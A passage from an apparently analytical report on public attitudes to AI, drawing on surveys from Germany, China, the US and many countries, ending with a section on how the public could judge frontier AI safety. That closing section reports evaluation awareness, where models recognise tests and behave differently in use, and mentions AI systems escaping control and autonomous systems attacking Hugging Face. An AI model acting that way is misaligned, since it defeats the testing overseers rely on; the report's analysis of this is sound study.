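The equation fits closely partly because the ratings were averaged. Each statement had about 232 ratings (1,100 × 15 ÷ 71). Individual valence ratings had a standard deviation of 58 points, but random differences between people shift an average of 232 ratings by only about 4 points (58 ÷ √232).

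The choice of statements also makes the equation look more predictive. "Improves our health" is obviously better than "is misused by criminals", and valence ratings vary widely when a list mixes such statements. The equation then predicts differences that are already plain from the wording. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their selection could also have distorted the correlation between risk and benefit.

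It is also unclear how far the three ratings are separate judgments. Something "useful" is usually also "positive", and benefit alone explains 82% of the variation in valence. Half the respondents finished the questionnaire in less than ten minutes, which is under eight seconds for each of their 75 ratings even if they did nothing else. The students in Finucane's study linked risk and benefit more closely when they had to hurry. If the German respondents were also answering from a quick overall feeling, the equation would fit well even though nobody had weighed risk against benefit.

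Some answers look hasty. Respondents gave "destroys humanity" an average valence of −43.4, which is less negative than the −45.5 they gave AI making hiring decisions. They can hardly have meant that human extinction would be better. They may have disregarded an outcome they thought unlikely, or misread the scale.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* also compares people instead of statements, by averaging each person's ratings over the 15 statements they saw. In this comparison, perceived risk and benefit explained 82% of the differences in valence between members of the public. Older people saw somewhat more risk and less benefit, but age, gender and scores on two questionnaires about readiness to use technology and AI together explained only 6% of the differences in perceived risk and 10% of those in perceived benefit.

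### Experts and the public

*Perception Gaps* also reports how 119 academic AI experts rated the same 71 statements. A journal version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in 2026. The table gives the average ratings on the same scale of −100 to +100.

| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
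| Valence | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts expected more from AI than the public did and saw less risk in it, but even they were slightly negative overall. In the dispute over GM food, by contrast, nearly all scientists thought the products safe and most of the public did not. The AI experts were less worried than the public about self-driving cars, but more negative on some other subjects. Their average valence was −78.1 for AI dividing society, compared with −40.1 among the public, and −51.0 for AI surveillance in public places, compared with −21.9.

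In the comparison between people, experts gave less weight to risk than the public did. The weights were 0.195 for risk and 0.623 for benefit among experts, and 0.361 and 0.703 among the public, so risk counted for about a third as much as benefit among experts and about half as much among the public. The difference between the two risk weights is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

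In the comparison between statements, however, the risk weight was nearly the same for experts (0.483) and the public (0.504), so experts disliked risky uses of AI about as much as other people did. But experts who saw more risk than other experts across all the uses were not much more negative about AI as a result, whereas members of the public who saw more risk than others usually were.

The gap in valence comes mainly from what the two groups perceive. If we put the experts' average risk and benefit into the public's equation for statements, we get:

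V = 0.014 − 0.504 × 0.193 + 0.710 × 0.153 = 0.025

If the public saw the same risks and benefits in AI as the experts do, but weighed them as it does now, it would like AI about as much as the experts do. Its valence would be +2.5, compared with −4.0 for the experts and −19.7 for the public now.

Expertise may not be the only reason for the difference, since people who like AI are more likely to make a career of it. The researchers contacted about 450 experts, mostly through their own networks and the author lists of journals and conferences, and those who replied may have been unusually keen on AI. Of the 119 experts in the sample, 93 were men, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 among the public.

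American surveys from 2024 found a similar gap, with AI experts far less concerned about AI than the public. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues report that 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm and a third were unsure. Some of this difference may be realistic, since someone who builds AI systems can expect to gain more from them than someone whose job they might replace.

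### Trust and perceived risk in China

In Siegrist's model, trust in institutions lowers perceived risk. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a Chinese survey study, found that trust in the technology itself does not always have this effect. Interviewers visited 10,294 adults at home across 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. The main analysis covers the 6,617 who did not answer "do not know" to key questions, so it leaves out many of the people who knew least about AI.

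Respondents rated the acceptability of eleven kinds of AI from 1 to 7. Household robots scored highest, at 5.66, and virtual companions lowest, at 3.96. Respondents also rated their agreement with statements about the benefits of AI, such as convenience, and its risks, such as job losses and invasions of privacy. Unlike the Germans, they rated both fairly high, averaging 4.97 for benefit and 4.50 for risk.

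The survey measured four kinds of trust in automated technology: a general readiness to trust it, and beliefs that it is competent, that it is benevolent and that it has integrity. All four went with higher perceived benefit. Their links with perceived risk differed:

| Kind of trust | Weight for perceived benefit | Weight for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| General readiness to trust | 0.023 | 0.066 |
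| Belief in competence | 0.134 | 0.017 (not significant) |
| Belief in benevolence | 0.028 | −0.198 |
| Belief in integrity | 0.156 | −0.019 (not significant) |

Only the belief that AI is benevolent was associated with lower perceived risk. People more inclined to trust automated technology in general saw slightly more risk in AI. *Beyond Risk Reduction* calls this "vigilant trust" and suggests that trusting people engage more with a new technology and so notice both its advantages and its dangers. A link between competence and risk is also plausible, because a very capable system can do more damage if it goes wrong.

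Surprisingly, people who saw more risk were slightly more willing to accept AI. The weight of perceived risk was +0.055, compared with +0.300 for perceived benefit. People who believed that AI is benevolent tended to see more benefit, which added 0.028 × 0.300 = 0.008 to acceptance. They also tended to see less risk, which contributed −0.198 × 0.055 = −0.011. These two effects roughly cancelled out, but people who thought AI benevolent were still slightly more accepting for other reasons.

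The positive link between perceived risk and acceptance appeared for the kind of AI that most people had heard of, but not for the least known kind. People may have heard a lot about the dangers of a popular product and decided to use it anyway, as buyers of early microwave ovens did. The survey cannot test this explanation because respondents answered it only once.

### Why more perceived risk can go with more support

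*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey on military AI, found something similar to the Chinese result in nine countries. The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents rated the benefits and risks of AI for society separately, so they could call it both very useful and very dangerous. They also judged how appropriate six military uses were, ranging from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention.

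Perceived benefit was the strongest predictor of support for military AI, ahead of general views on the use of military force. People who saw more risk in AI supported its military use more, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted before collecting the data. They suggest that some people see a dangerous technology as one their country needs.

That explanation makes sense for weapons, but hardly for household robots. A simpler explanation could cover both surveys, which asked about the risks of AI in general and then about the acceptance of particular uses. Someone who fears that AI will cause mass unemployment can still want a robot to clean the floor. Brauner and colleagues instead asked about the risk and valence of the same statement, so a person who thought a use dangerous had an obvious reason to rate it negatively.

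The answer scales may also have contributed. In the Chinese survey, high numbers meant more trust, more benefit, more risk and more acceptance. Some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make all four rise together. *Beyond Risk Reduction* reports that a standard check for such problems found nothing serious, but a mild habit could be enough to produce a weight as small as 0.055. The German scales could instead have exaggerated the trade-off. If the words appeared on screen in the order Brauner and colleagues list them, a person who always chose the right-hand end would have rated every use of AI as high-risk, useless and negative.

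The trade-off model's assumption that perceived risk counts against a technology is therefore most reliable when people judge the risk and the value of the same use. General worry about AI poorly predicts which uses a person will refuse. Perceived benefit is more consistent, since it went with a more favourable response in Germany, in China and in the nine-country survey.

### What people weigh when they think about legal AI

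A single rating of "risk" does not show what a person fears, so Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans to explain their views in their own words. In June 2025 the participants read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each ask an AI system for legal advice. When they cannot agree, they go to court, where another AI system settles the dispute without a human judge.

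Participants named 17 kinds of risk from AI legal advice but only 8 kinds of benefit. They most often worried about errors, followed by gaps in the system's information and the lack of a human element, such as empathy. The main benefits were help with procedures and documents, and savings of time and money. When AI replaced the judge, errors were still the most common worry, but the lack of a human element rose to second.

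Participants leaned slightly towards acceptance, although they had thought of more kinds of risk than benefit. They rated their agreement that the benefits outweighed the risks at 3.29 out of 5 (where 3 is neutral) for advice and 3.28 for settling the dispute. Evidently, the number of different risks people can name does not show how much those risks matter to them. One participant wrote that AI "cannot replace human thinking, but it can support us in our thinking".

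This mild approval contrasts with the −43.3 that Brauner and colleagues found for AI that "administers justice in legal matters". The samples and questions differed, so we cannot tell whether Germans had changed their minds. A rent dispute is also less alarming than justice in general, which could include prison sentences. Participants in the later study had also just spent several minutes thinking about benefits, which a short statement does not prompt people to do.

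Kieslich and colleagues found that the clearest predictor of a favourable answer was a belief that AI gives fair and unbiased recommendations. Opinions of the existing German courts made no clear difference, so support for legal AI does not seem to come mainly from people who are dissatisfied with judges. Knowledge of AI and regular use of it also had no clear effect. Together, all the characteristics explained only about 11% of the differences in people's answers.

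### Control, dread and the unknown

Participants in these studies did not rate AI on the nine scales of the 1978 questionnaire, so the results cannot be used to place AI on Slovic's map of dread risk and unknown risk. The results do hint at which features of AI make it seem dangerous.

A catastrophic outcome does not seem to be enough for people to rate an AI scenario as high-risk. In the German ratings, AI that "destroys humanity" scored 42.3 for risk, well below AI that "supervises our private life" (67.1) or "makes political decisions" (62.8). Respondents were rating personal risk, so they may have thought of things that could plausibly happen to them.

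Lack of control, which was part of dread risk in the 2013 repeat of the questionnaire, fits the ratings better. The German respondents approved of AI that carries out medical diagnoses (+16.0) but not of AI that decides on medical treatments (−15.1), and they gave the second a risk rating more than twice as high. A doctor can overrule an AI's diagnosis, but saying that AI decides on the treatment suggests that nobody will overrule it. The AI experts approved of AI that decides on treatments (+38.5). When Brauner and colleagues asked what the regulation of AI should focus on, 45% of the public chose human control and supervision, and 5% chose robustness and security.

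Control mattered for military AI too. Support fell as the systems became more automated and was lowest in every country for the fully autonomous lethal system. Jungherr and colleagues also measured whether people believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This belief resembles the absolute opposition to GM food that Scott et al. found, since it leaves no room for a trade-off. But it was related mainly to opinions of the fully autonomous lethal system and had little relation to support for military AI in general. People can evidently reject one use of AI outright and still weigh the risks and benefits of others.

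The evidence on unknown risk is more mixed. If AI seemed dangerous mainly because it is new and hard to understand, people who knew more about it should see less risk. In Germany, people who felt better able to understand and use AI saw slightly less risk (a correlation of −0.18) and more benefit (0.27). In China, people who knew more about AI saw more benefit but also more risk. *Perception Gaps* cites a study by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier. Knowing about AI can mean knowing how to use it or what can go wrong, and a questionnaire that mostly measures the first may find less fear than one that mostly measures the second.

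## Whether wider use has made AI more accepted, 2022 to 2026

In January 2025 Google announced that people were becoming more positive about AI as more of them used it. *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* (Walker, 2025) cited a survey in which Google and the polling company Ipsos questioned 21,000 people in 21 countries. The share who used AI had risen by ten percentage points to 48%.

Google sells AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The announcement also conflates two claims. The first is that people who use AI are more favourable to it than people who don't, and the second is that a society becomes more favourable as use spreads. American polls support the first and mostly contradict the second.

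### Use and opinion year by year

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans almost the same question: does the increased use of AI in daily life make them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? The table shows their answers beside the share of adults who had used ChatGPT. The answers come from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, and the ChatGPT figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

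| Year | Have used ChatGPT | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | – | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 18% | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% | 9% |

Americans' concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when fewer than one adult in five had tried ChatGPT, so disappointed users cannot account for most of the rise. ChatGPT use has more than doubled since then and concern has hardly changed, so wider use has not reassured Americans or, on this measure, alarmed them further.

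Pew changed both questions slightly. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition. In 2026 it began asking about ChatGPT together with other chatbots, such as Google's Gemini, which 24% of adults used. Other surveys also show use growing quickly. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

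Worldwide figures are much less certain. Chambers, in *Global AI adoption surges, but gaps emerge between nations, finds Microsoft*, reports an estimate that one person in six, or nearly 1.4 billion people, used AI in 2025. Yet Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 66% of respondents to a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG said they used AI regularly. That survey was online, so it missed people without internet access and, in poorer countries, over-represented people who were young, urban and educated.

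Other American polls have moved more than Pew's. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Opinion should not have reversed direction if familiarity steadily made people like AI or steadily put them off it.

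Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a sharper decline. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. But the share who expected more good fell only four points, from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell seven. Many of the new pessimists may therefore have been undecided before, rather than optimistic.

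In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In February, 63% had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, so there is no sign of a rapid change over those months.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys that had recruited people at random. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the wording of the questions affected the results a good deal. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people took it, and only 9% gave a positive answer in the Pew and Gallup surveys.

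Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A smaller but still large share, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction in an October poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). People can evidently be concerned about a catastrophe they think unlikely, so the 73% figure doesn't measure how many expect one.

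The second claim has more support outside the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports results from an Ipsos survey that covered 30 countries in 2025. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Between 2022 and 2025, it rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France. But the share who said AI products made them nervous also rose, to 52%, much as perceived risk and perceived benefit both rose for genetically modified food. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* describes excitement and nervousness as nearly equal worldwide, with many people feeling both.

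### How users can like AI more without a country liking it more

Americans who use AI see it more favourably than those who don't. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey from June and July 2026 on the effect people expected AI to have on the United States over ten years. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. Among heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day, 29% expected a positive effect and 29% a negative one.

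Experience may have improved the users' opinion, or people who already liked AI may have been more likely to start using it. The second process is called selection, and it can produce a large gap between users and non-users without changing anyone's mind. The share of a population that favours AI is:

F = u·U + (1 − u)·N

Here u is the share of people who use AI, U is the share of users who favour it, and N is the share of non-users who favour it.

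In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 40 like AI and 60 dislike it. The only users in the first year are 20 of the people who like it. So 100% of users like AI, compared with 25% of non-users (20 of 80), and the share for the whole town is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40.

By the third year 50 people use AI, made up of all 40 who like it and 10 who dislike it but need it for work. Among users 80% are favourable, and among non-users none are, so the share of the whole town in favour is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.40. Use has more than doubled, and users are still far more favourable than non-users. Favour has fallen within both groups, but the town's overall opinion has not changed.

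We can roughly estimate how much of the gap between users and non-users might come from experience. In the Annenberg survey, about 35% of all users expected a negative effect, compared with 54% of non-users, a gap of 19 points. ChatGPT use rose by 26 points between 2023 and 2026. If experience caused the whole gap, this rise should have reduced the negative share of the population by about 5 points (0.26 × 19). In Pew's surveys, however, concern was 52% in both years. The comparison is loose because the two surveys asked different questions, but either much of the gap comes from selection, or something else worried people enough to offset the effect of experience.

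The Annenberg researchers had asked the same question in February and March, and 1,241 people answered both times. The table shows how the groups changed from spring to summer.

| Use of AI in the past month | Share of adults | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% → 21% | 11% → 9% | 46% → 54% |
| Light | 45% → 45% | 15% → 14% | 47% → 40% |
| Heavy | 38% → 34% | 23% → 29% | 34% → 29% |
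| Everyone | | 17% → 18% | 42% → 39% |

In four months the gap in opinion between heavy users and non-users widened greatly, while overall opinion barely moved. We would expect this if some people with a low opinion of AI cut back or stopped using it, because the remaining heavy users would then be more favourable on average and non-users less so. The share of non-users who were unsure also fell, from 23% to 15%, which could be because former users with firm opinions had joined the group.

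The evidence is only suggestive. The summer survey had 253 non-users, so figures for that group could be off by about eight points, and the published tables do not follow the people whose habits changed. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers recruit people who don't use AI, give a random half free access and some training, and ask everyone the same questions before and several months after. The difference between the two halves would show how using AI changes people's answers, at least among those willing to try it.

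Heavy users of AI also differ from non-users much more on some questions than on others. In the spring, 72% of heavy users expected AI to be good for medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. In the summer, 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected it to be bad for privacy. Most of both groups thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users).

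### Familiarity, knowledge and confidence

Findings on familiarity with AI appear to conflict. In a 2024 systematic review, Krieger and colleagues found that people more familiar with AI tended to see less risk in it. In 2025, Tully, Longoni and Appel reported that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to using it, partly because it seemed magical to them.

Both can be true, because people can use AI without understanding it. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, about half the respondents did not feel they understood AI, yet three in five said they could use it effectively. Chatbots accept ordinary language, so a person can become an experienced user and still know little about how they work or fail. People can also be receptive to AI while seeing risk in it, as in the Chinese survey.

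Americans who say they know a lot about AI have stronger feelings in both directions. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 12% of those who said they knew a great deal were very excited and 50% were very concerned. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 3% and 31%. People rated their own knowledge, so some of them may just be confident people with strong opinions. Still, these answers give little reason to expect the public to worry less once it is better informed.

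Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, studied 139 students and recent graduates, most of them in computer science and data science programmes at one American university. They first rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as bias and loss of privacy. They then read descriptions of ten uses of AI, such as a platform that ranks job applicants, and rated how risky each use seemed and how willing they would be to adopt it. The descriptions did not mention what might go wrong.

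Overall, students who saw more risk were less willing to adopt AI, as the trade-off model predicts. But students who specialised in AI were more concerned than other students about the named risks, less likely to notice risks in the examples, and more willing to adopt the systems. Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation". The specialists could also have been right that some of the examples were fairly safe, since the study had no correct answers to check their judgements against. Only 23 students did not specialise in AI, so the contrast needs a larger study.

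The views of young Americans are hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI makes people accept it. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

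Age affects more than how much people use AI. For example, people starting their careers have more working years ahead in which AI might replace them. The pattern is also not universal. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, found that older adults and people who used the internet less were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI.

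### Self-driving taxis and other work people can judge

Self-driving taxis operate in the street, where passengers, cyclists and other drivers can watch them, while most of what AI does happens on a screen or inside a company's computers. If people come to accept AI by seeing that it works, opinion of AI drivers should improve early.

There are signs that wider use has made AI more accepted. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 whether AI did various tasks better than people, worse or about as well. The share who answered "worse" fell by five points for medical advice, six for financial advice and seven for driving a car, the largest fall for any task. Most of those who changed their answer moved only to "about as well", and the share who thought AI drove better hardly changed.

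Seven points in three years is a modest gain, and not much larger than the gain for advice, which is far harder for an ordinary person to check. Seeing self-driving taxis can therefore explain only part of the gain, if any. The taxis also run only in some cities, so these national figures mix people who pass them every day with people who have only read about them. A better test would survey a city before and after the taxis arrive, alongside a similar city without them, much as Kolodinsky and Lusk compared Vermont with the rest of the country.

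Such a test would also need frequent surveys to measure the effect of accidents. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Two polls three years apart cannot show whether an event like this alarmed people for a week or a year.

Gallup's results show that people can become more impressed by AI without becoming more favourable to it. Americans rated AI's abilities somewhat higher in 2026 than in 2023, but almost the same share thought it did more harm than good. Quinnipiac found something similar when it asked people to imagine an AI tool proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the tool alone, 14% on the human alone, and 81% wanted both. Some of those who wanted both may have reasoned that two readers catch more mistakes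 than one, but most people evidently do not think greater accuracy is enough reason to remove the human.

### Differences between countries

Public feeling about AI in the United States is unusual. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents a Gallup survey, run with Microsoft, of people's feelings about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of the survey's 37 countries, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

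*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that frequent users generally trusted AI more and worried about it less, and that countries where more people used AI tended to be more positive about it. But several rich countries with many daily AI users, including the Netherlands, Canada, Britain and New Zealand, were among the most worried. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Diego-Rosell told Gault that the survey could not show whether using AI reduces worry or whether less worried people are more willing to use it.

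Pew's 25-country survey found more pessimism. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. People can also like a tool and still expect it to cause problems. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries.

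Whether the countries that use AI most also like it most depends on how researchers measure use. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia used AI regularly at work, and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it regularly at work and 40% to 48% trusted it. But Stanford HAI notes that richer countries have higher rates of use when researchers estimate it across whole populations. Microsoft reports that uptake in the northern hemisphere is nearly twice the southern rate. An online survey of employees in Nigeria mostly reaches educated city dwellers, who may be both the heaviest users and the most enthusiastic.

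Nervousness about AI can also rise where use is high. In India it rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase of any country in the Ipsos survey, while excitement rose two points.

Trust in government may explain some of the differences. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey, compared with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. Pew Research Center found higher trust among Americans, at 44%, but only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. Pew also found that people who are keener on AI are more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Trust in regulators might make people more comfortable with AI, or people who already like AI might think its regulation is less likely to go wrong.

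Diego-Rosell also suggests that people may report more worry about AI because they are already under stress. This explanation is plausible for Palestinians living through a war, but it is less clear why it would apply to New Zealanders.

### Jobs, news and distrust of companies

Americans' fears about jobs have grown along with their use of AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In Gallup's polls, it rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Far fewer people worry about their own jobs, with 30% of employed Americans telling Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21%.

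It is not clear that young people's pessimism comes from this fear. Quinnipiac found that 81% of adults born since 1997 expected fewer jobs, more than in any older generation. But in Gallup's survey, 75% of adults under 30 expected this, compared with 84% of those aged 45 to 59. CBS News also found younger people somewhat less worried about jobs, and suggested that this might be because they were more familiar with AI. Pollsters disagree about which generation worries more, so it is too early to explain the difference.

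People also rate AI as worse for society than for themselves. In ABC's October poll, 57% called it bad for society, while 49% called it bad for them personally and 50% called it good. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar gap, with 40% expecting harm to society and 31% expecting harm to themselves. People who use a chatbot can see how it affects their own work, but they have to rely on others to learn how it affects elections or employment, so a good experience with it may not change their opinion of its wider effects.

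Much of what Americans heard about AI from other people in 2026 was alarming. Gault mentions company insiders who said that AI could end all life on Earth, and reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People are likely to take such warnings seriously when they come from the companies that make the technology.

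But Quinnipiac and Gallup recorded their declines in March and May 2026, so news from the late summer and autumn cannot have caused them. Nor can it explain the largest change in Pew's series, which came three years earlier. News may have kept people worried or made particular dangers more vivid. Researchers would need to poll the same people shortly before and after a major story to show that news changed their overall view.

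About six in ten Americans told Pew they were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In Gallup's surveys, the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. Favourable views of AI also fell over this period. However, trust was somewhat higher in 2026 than in 2023, even though about the same share of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in both years. As with genetically modified food, distrust may also be another way to express a general dislike of the technology.

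Party politics also affects attitudes to AI. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Americans of both parties use the same chatbots, so different experiences of the product are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

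The clearest recent change in American opinion about AI is growing opposition to local data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. Between the spring and summer of 2026, the share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% in the Annenberg survey, and it rose just as much among people who answered both times. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country did not rise. When Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data centre for their reasons, 72% named electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Regular use of AI makes little difference to this opposition. In the summer survey, 60% of heavy users opposed a data centre in their area, as did 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month.

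## How the public could know whether frontier AI is safe

People who live near a data centre can hear its fans and read their electricity bills, but they can't tell whether the AI models it runs are safe. Milk drinkers couldn't see bacteria either, so they came to rely on a legally defined heating process, inspectors who checked it, and decades of experience. Frontier AI has no standard process for making a model safe and no simple test of whether it is, and companies replace their models too often for any one of them to build up a long record.

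### Frontier AI and milk, point by point

| | Pasteurised milk | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Much the same process for decades | New models every few months |
| Purpose | Killing germs in a drink | Almost anything people do with a computer |
| Hazards | Mostly known germs | Some demonstrated, others disputed |
| Tracing harm | Often possible, from patients back to a dairy | Possible for some incidents, very hard for others |
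| Refusing exposure | People can avoid milk | People can avoid a chatbot, but not other people's use of AI |
| Benefit to the user | Mostly invisible | Often visible within minutes |

A good safety record is most useful when the product stays the same. Each year of safe milk added evidence about the same heating process, but a new AI model may have abilities and faults that the previous one lacked. The models are also changing faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

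A company can change what its AI can do without changing the model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, made this point in remarks reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A weaker model with better software around it can outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may miss part of the danger.

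Some of the hazards are well established. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that, with the right tools and access, the company's Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Whether AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe is much more disputed. Scientists once disagreed about milk too, when Robert Koch denied that the cattle form of tuberculosis endangered people. A Royal Commission settled that question with experiments, but researchers cannot deliberately cause an AI catastrophe to find out whether one is possible.

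Harm from AI is sometimes easy to trace. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, and everyone soon knew whose they were. It is much harder for a rejected job applicant to find out whether an AI system misread her application, or for a patient to show that a chatbot's advice delayed his treatment. Health officers could trace typhoid to one dairy because many people fell ill at once and had all drunk its milk, but scattered mistakes by an AI system don't form a cluster like that.

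Refusing to use AI protects people from only some of its risks. Someone who never uses a chatbot could still lose money if a criminal used one to break into a bank. AI is partly like the microwave oven, which a family could unplug, and partly like the microwaves beamed at the American embassy in Moscow, which the diplomats had no way to turn off.

People can judge the benefits of AI for themselves more easily than they could judge those of pasteurised milk. A programmer can run the code that a model wrote, and a student can check whether an explanation makes sense. Trying a model also gives some evidence about safety, but not much. If a model makes a serious mistake in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.05 for p = 0.003 and n = 1,000. A person who has had 1,000 independent answers without a serious mistake can be fairly confident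 only that the rate of such mistakes is below 3 in 1,000.

That would be reassuring for one person's letters, but if a million people each asked one question a day, a model just below this limit could still make almost 3,000 serious mistakes daily. The calculation also assumes that the user notices every mistake, keeps asking similar questions and keeps using the same model.

### What tests of a model can show

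Companies test their own models before releasing them, and they sometimes publish unwelcome results. Astra was the first model to which OpenAI gave its highest danger rating for cyberattacks, "Critical", which required stronger safeguards. This is some evidence of candour, although customers also learn from the announcement how capable the product is. But OpenAI defined the rating, ran the tests and decided which safeguards were enough. In the dairy trade, the law set the required temperature and someone other than the dairy could check the milk.

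AI models may also recognise that they are being tested. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models are working against their developers, lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main limits of testing a finished model. A model that recognises a test may do what the testers want during it and behave differently in ordinary use. The phosphatase test for milk does not have this problem, because the enzyme breaks down in the same way whether or not an inspector is going to measure it.

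A hypothetical example shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to:

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.012

Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test 60% of the time, and always passes when it does. Its overall chance of passing is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, and the chance that a model which has passed is dangerous becomes:

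(0.10 × 0.64) ÷ (0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.070

The test now reduces the risk from 10% to only 7%, rather than to about 1%. Repeating the test would add little if the model recognised it by the same clues each time.

Testing a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research points out that some of the most serious dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before releasing it, and that the attack on Hugging Face originated well before the final stage of development. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where staff use the model. Dairy inspectors had a similar problem with finished milk. Bacteria counts were erratic, so it was more useful to check how the dairy had heated the milk. Inspectors of AI could similarly examine how a company trains, monitors and uses its models, but outsiders can do this only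 if the company gives them access.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

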